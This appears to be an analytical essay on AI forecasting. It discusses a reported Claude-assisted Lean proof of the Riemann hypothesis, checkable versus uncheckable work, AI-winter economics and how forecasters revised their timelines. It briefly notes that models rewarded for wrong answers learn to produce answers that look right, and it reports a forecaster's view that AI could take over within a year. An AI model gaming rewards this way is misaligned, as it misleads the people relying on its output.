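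On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and these determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One consequence is that for every $x$ above 2,657,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

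where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard smooth estimate of that number. Up to a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

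The AI had human guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler version of the problem to a setting where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had circulated a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If his draft is correct, people could solve the problem without AI in 2026, so the AI proof is slightly weaker evidence that AI has abilities people lack.

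Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Aaronson had made a similar argument after Navier–Stokes. He writes that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium Problem was a reason to worry, so they should not invent reasons to dismiss it now. He is right that a forecaster should respect the test she set beforehand. If she thought in 2006 that only an AI close to general intelligence could solve a Millennium Problem, she should change her forecast a lot when an AI solves one.

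But she may also learn that it was a bad test. In 1973 Lighthill treated chess as a useful measure of general machine intelligence, but playing chess turned out to require very little of it. Mathematics is better evidence than chess was, because the models that prove theorems can also write software, while chess programs could only play chess. Still, Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and yet struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

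### When nobody can check the answer

A reliable checker makes even a very low success rate useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If an AI's attempts at a proof succeed one time in a thousand, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct proof, and a program like Lean's checker can find it among the failures. If the checker also accepted 1% of wrong proofs, only about 9% of the proofs it accepted would be correct, and more attempts would mostly add wrong proofs to the accepted ones. A person judging business plans or research proposals surely accepts far more than 1% of the bad ones.

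Reinforcement learning benefits from a checker for the same reason. If the reward often goes to wrong answers, the model learns to produce answers that look right.

The Riemann project itself gives a small example of the difference. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the attempt grew to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". No program can check whether an explanation is clear. (Explaining 17 million lines of code would be very hard for a person too.)

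Ideas in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in wedding planning, because researchers can test most of them but may need expensive experiments. Making and testing 5,000 attempts costs $15 million at $3,000 each, but $15 billion if each test requires a $3 million training run. At the higher price, a company has to rely on judgment to choose a few promising ideas, and models' judgment is still poor.

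Success may carry over, because finding a long proof also requires judgment about which ideas to pursue, and no checker could have confirmed Claude's suggestion until somebody had worked out the rest of the argument. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that people valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Mathematicians will spend the next few months looking for such ideas in the 17 million lines. Finding them would be better evidence of research judgment than the proof's correctness is. If the proof turns out to be mostly an enormous search, a forecaster should count it largely as further progress on checkable work.

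### What could cause another winter

The early AI winters were possible partly because the field had few sources of money. Haigh notes that it depended on a handful of government agencies and had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential. One committee's report could therefore remove most of the funding for a whole line of research. Today AI companies sell to many customers and investment is much larger, so no single funder could end the boom by withdrawing. Large technology companies expected to invest about $364 billion in 2025 alone.

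Expert systems also had paying customers, though, and lost them within a few years. Whether customers keep paying depends a lot on how much human work AI still needs. Let the cost of a person doing a job be 1. An AI attempt costs $c$ and checking it costs $v$. The attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and a person redoes the job if it fails. Using AI saves money only if

$$c+v+(1-s)<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s>c+v.$$

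If checking the AI's work takes 60% as long as doing the job, and running the AI adds another 5% of the job's cost, the AI must succeed more than 65% of the time to be worth using. For a proof in Lean, $v$ is close to zero, so the AI can be worth paying for even if its success rate is low. In ALPAC's own experiment, correcting a machine translation took as long as translating from scratch, so no success rate would have been high enough. For the companies that imitated DEC, the salaries of the people who maintained the rules made $c$ too large.

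An AI winter would therefore be more likely if AI stayed much better at checkable work than at everything else. Coding could remain very profitable, but companies are probably spending more than coding alone would justify, because they expect AI to do most other office work soon.

The growth of spending is another weakness. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples each year, so its revenue has to grow extremely fast as well. Suppose a company spends as much on compute as it earns. If its spending quadruples each year and its revenue only doubles, after three years it spends eight times what it earns. Investors would have to pay the difference, and they might refuse even though revenue was still doubling. Leading companies could also lose their customers to cheaper models that are almost as good, much as the makers of Lisp machines lost theirs to ordinary workstations.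 People would then keep using AI while the leading companies ran out of money to improve it.

A fall in funding would probably slow research more than it did in the 1970s. The number of people in AI could nearly triple then because most of them didn't depend on the few laboratories that lost money. Today only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and universities couldn't take over that work. But existing data centres would keep running, and their owners might rent them out cheaply, so researchers could still test new ideas at a moderate scale. If AI needs a new idea rather than more compute, a fall in funding might delay it much less than the size of the cut would suggest.

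## How forecasters have revised their timelines

Forecasters have had to interpret this evidence as it came in. Nobody can score their timelines yet, because the milestones haven't arrived. But many of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and some forecasters published their reasons each time they changed a date.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish in leading AI venues when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not the machines are adopted. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

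The underlying change of opinion between the two surveys was modest, even though ChatGPT came out between them and the median date moved thirteen years earlier. When a median is decades away, a small change in the yearly probability moves it a long way. If the probability is the same every year, a median 38 years away implies 1.8% a year, and a median 24 years away implies 2.9%. Those probabilities would put the 10% date about six years away in 2022 and a little under four years away in 2023, which is close to what the researchers said.

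People who follow AI forecasting give much earlier dates. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of 421 people who took a survey about AI progress in 2025, and half expected machines of this kind by 2030. Most had heard of the survey through posts on X or an AI newsletter, and few had worked in the field for more than five years. Their answers therefore don't show how much researchers in general have revised their timelines since 2023.

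### Forecasts that have come due

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. They were closer on MMLU, predicting 57% when the actual score was 68%, and they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would handle inputs designed to cause errors.

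In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave an 8.6% chance. Two companies' models reached that score in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, whose experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve at coding. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of the year soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

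The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both groups expected an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon of a working week would correspond to an 80% time horizon of about ten hours if $\beta=1$ in METR's curve. By that rough conversion, within months of the forecast AI passed the eight-hour level that the median expert had expected by 2030.

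The people in Epoch AI's review did better.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
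| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train hard for it. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench that might bring scrutiny. Their largest error was underestimating revenue. They started from a figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the growth many of them assumed would have led to at most $19 billion.

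Forecasts of famous mathematical results were much too late. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance of yes on isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). On a related question, the median forecast from 21 people for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, which implies about a 2% chance in the next year if a solution was equally likely every year. Another 61 people expected the next Millennium Problem to be solved in September 2031, and their range began in October 2028. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

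The 2059 date is weak evidence about serious forecasters because it comes from twenty-one people answering a minor question, who may not have thought about it for long. The institute's panel is better evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. If the annual chance is constant over those fifteen years, these forecasts imply about 10.5% and 2.4% a year. A solution within the first year was therefore more than four times as likely on the optimists' view, and should have moved anyone undecided between the two groups a good way towards the optimists, at least about mathematics.

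Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would hardly change their estimates, because many expected that by 2027 anyway. When METR estimated in autumn 2026 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, models still couldn't design useful evaluations, so at least part of the acceleration came before the month-long test result that these forecasters had said would raise their estimates.

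### Individual forecasters

Some revisions come entirely from new inputs. Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, built a model of AI automation that gave a date of 2040 for AGI. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's December update. The roboticist Hans Moravec moved his date later, from 2010 in his 1988 forecast to 2040 in his 1999 forecast.

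Ryan Greenblatt revised his timelines after GPT-5's release in August 2025. In a post for Redwood Research, he gave a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would require time horizons to double every 96 days, but he expected them to double about every 170 days. After that milestone, he expected at least another year, and more likely two, to pass before AI could do all research engineering. He therefore thought most ways of automating AI research before 2028 would need a large breakthrough that broke the trend.

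His expected doubling time would have brought a two-week time horizon around the start of 2028. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, GPT-6 Astra's successors would reach it around the start of 2027. So time horizons have grown at close to the speed he thought unlikely, using mostly known methods. Lengthening his timeline in August was still reasonable, but his assumption that fast progress would need a breakthrough has held up less well.

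Ajeya Cotra's forecast went wrong more quickly. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Five weeks later, she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR was already estimating a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

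That revision now looks too large. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was one working week, or about 40 hours, which is the top of her original range. Another doubling by the end of December would raise it to only 80 hours. Her first median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her revised figure is so far too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison isn't exact, because METR's November tasks differed from the earlier ones and companies have released stronger models since. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, so she should have revised her forecast less in response to it.

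She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right. If full automation doesn't happen by then, that will be the outcome she considered most likely.

Rob Wiblin's revision was more gradual. In January 2026 he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved each of these dates about a year earlier. He reviewed eight pieces of evidence and judged that five favoured an earlier date, one favoured a later date, one was ambiguous and one was what he had expected.

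One of the five was a correction of his earlier argument. He had thought that more than half of the gains in 2025 came from letting models use more computation on each question, and that this would eventually make them too expensive. Later analysis found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost for the same task. He was right to shorten his timeline in response, even though nothing about AI had changed.

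### AI 2027 and its model

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more openly than almost anyone. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *AI 2027* presented this as one possible future. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These are consistent because a distribution with a long tail of late dates has its median after its peak.

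Critics concentrated on the model behind the dates. It allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, so that the time horizon became infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the last, all the doublings together take

$$d+dr+dr^2+\cdots=\frac{d}{1-r}.$$

With $d=4$, this is 40 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and about 27 months if it is 15% shorter. A few years of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish between these two rates. Critics also pointed out that a graph the group shared did not match a typical run of its model. The group admitted several mistakes and paid one critic $500 for finding them. It still defended its main conclusion, that AI could plausibly outperform the best human programmers by 2027.

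A new model replaced the earlier one in December 2025. With Eli Lifland's best guesses as inputs, the forecast date for AI that outperforms the best programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| New estimates of the parameters | about 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year later |
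| Compute for experiments included as an input | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of these five years came from AI improving more slowly than the old model had predicted. Almost all the rest came from better modelling and new assumptions. The old model did not account for ideas becoming harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before AI could do all the coding.

Fixing these mistakes was right, but it may have made the forecast worse. The largest change was to the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that the speed-up was much larger than the new model predicted. The old model may have been roughly right about the speed-up only because its errors partly cancelled, so correcting one without the other would have made the forecast less accurate.

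Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted with the new model. After so much progress in the last five years, he found it hard to believe that the Automated Coder was more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, but added a year out of caution, for a median of 2030. Lifland set his median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

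Kokotajlo also wrote that his timeline would shorten if benchmark trends held or accelerated, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. It would lengthen if revenue only doubled. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

### Three revisions in 2026

The slowdown didn't come, and the group's medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
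| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Before the April revision, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what happened in 2025. It found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. SWE-bench Verified scores had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

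The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had already moved it slightly since December. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every 4 months, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

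Kokotajlo may have counted the same evidence twice. Opus 4.6's high score already made the estimated trend faster, so lowering the requirement because of that score would count it again. The two changes were separate if he lowered the requirement because the model was more useful in practice than its score suggested. Coding agents did become much more useful over the winter, so lowering the requirement seems at least partly justified.

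In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the extra productivity, $u-1$ for a speed-up of $u$, grows exponentially with doubling time $d$. The time until the speed-up reaches the Automated Coder's level $U$ is then

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo guessed that the present speed-up was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive at a speed-up of 20. These guesses put the Automated Coder $5\log_2 19\approx21$ months away, in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, the upper end of what METR had measured in a study, it would be 33 months away. If Anthropic's April staff survey is taken at face value, with a speed-up of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the Automated Coder would arrive about nine months after April,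 in early 2027.

Methods based on time horizons, programmers' productivity and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But all three depend on the same AI models improving, and the same people chose the uncertain inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The medians moved only a little that month.

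### Filtering simulated futures

In November the group changed its forecast again, by much more. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland's date must have been 2030 or later, since the Superhuman AI Researcher cannot come before the Automated Coder. After METR's report on Anthropic, all of them thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

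Lifland and colleagues reached this partly by filtering simulated futures. They ran their model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in those runs. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, because input values that more often produce the observed speed-up make up a larger share of the remaining runs.

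An invented example shows how strongly filtering can change a forecast.

| Kind of future | Share of all runs | Share of these with the observed speed-up | Share of runs left after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 70% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Medium | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| Fast | 5% | 50% | 70% |

Only 3.6% of the runs remain, about the same as the under 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the real model. The share of fast futures rises from 5% to more than two-thirds.

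In the real model, the median date after filtering was February 2027, three months away. When the group also required runs to show AI speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later because the speed-up had grown more slowly in those runs than in most of the others. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's forecast of some time in 2027 is more cautious than its filtered model.

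That caution is sensible, because an observation that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that her model is badly wrong, and that the observed speed-up had a 30% chance of happening if it is, compared with 3.6% under the model. After seeing the speed-up, she should put the chance that her model is wrong at 48%. The few surviving runs also come from extreme combinations of inputs, which the model's builders had the least reason to examine carefully.

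Filtering on a speed-up of exactly 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose METR's report was ten times as likely to appear if AI really was speeding up progress that much than if it wasn't. A forecaster who fully trusted a model that gave such a speed-up a 4% chance should raise her probability only to 29%. To accept the speed-up as likely, she has to trust the model less or think the report is much stronger evidence than that. The model had already needed large repairs, which was a reason to trust it less, and Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, which was a reason to give the report more weight.

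### Too much or too late

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but within weeks he decided that people were revising too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied how well AI improves AI research. The report contains no evidence about how quickly an AI that excels at AI research would learn everything else. That learning might require data from other fields that is slow to collect, and someone who expected superintelligence to arrive late for this reason has learned little from the report. This objection applies much more to the group's 35% to 65% for AI that can do all white-collar work than to its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

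Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic increased its compute for experiments faster than before. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. He calculates that doubling the growth of experimental compute could by itself make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. AI would then account for less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

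His third argument is about how much AI speeds up researchers. He had earlier used a factor of 7 to explain METR's result. But in the model he used, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, and he doubts Anthropic's staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team or 30% of its compute to keep the newest AI. He converts this into a speed-up of only 1.3. However, the alternative OpenAI offered was GPT-5.2, already a useful model, so the answer measures only the gain since late 2025. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3.

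A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a different explanation. When the pace of frontier progress doubled in 2024, almost all of the change was at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's pace stayed about the same until late 2025 and then doubled too. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may simply be the delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's doubling is no reason to expect further acceleration. The comment doesn't explain why METR's staff, who saw the private evidence, attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

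Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions went in the right direction but that some people revised too much. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, so many people were making revisions they should have made earlier. By the rule about expected revisions, anyone who thought METR would probably confirm Anthropic's account should have made most of their revision before the report came out.

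Other well-known forecasters revised their timelines at about the same time. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025 Patel had given only even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. These revisions add little support to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the forecasters had read the same report and were talking to each other.

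The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all went the same way. This is only weak evidence that it was reacting too slowly each time, because three revisions that were equally likely to go either way would match a quarter of the time. The December revision mainly corrected a poor model. The April revision was mostly a good response to new data, though it may have counted some of the evidence twice. The November revision was partly overdue, since the model had given far too low a probability to a speed-up like Anthropic's, but its size depends on an estimate that METR would not have been surprised to find near 1.3. Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat below 50% seems a better response to that uncertainty than the group's.

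### Forecasters with long timelines

Ege Erdil bases his case for timelines of several decades on AI's effect on the economy, where surprises have also pointed to shorter timelines. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year. Nobody expects revenue to keep growing this fast until 2031, and Erdil had predicted a slowdown. But with each year of faster growth, the slowdown has to be sharper to give the same late date.

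Data from inside AI companies give more support to long timelines. Naam compares the task lengths in *AI 2027* with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's tasks are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. However, Lifland and colleagues calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up research. Both findings can be true if AI greatly speeds up research while people still divide the work into short tasks and check the results. A forecaster who believed that research would accelerate only after AI could work alone for months should revise that belief, but may still doubt that such AI is close.

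Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy over decades. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, however quickly the technology improves. Faster research at Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence against their view. It would be much stronger evidence if hospitals, courts and banks let AI take over important decisions within a year or two of its becoming able to make them.
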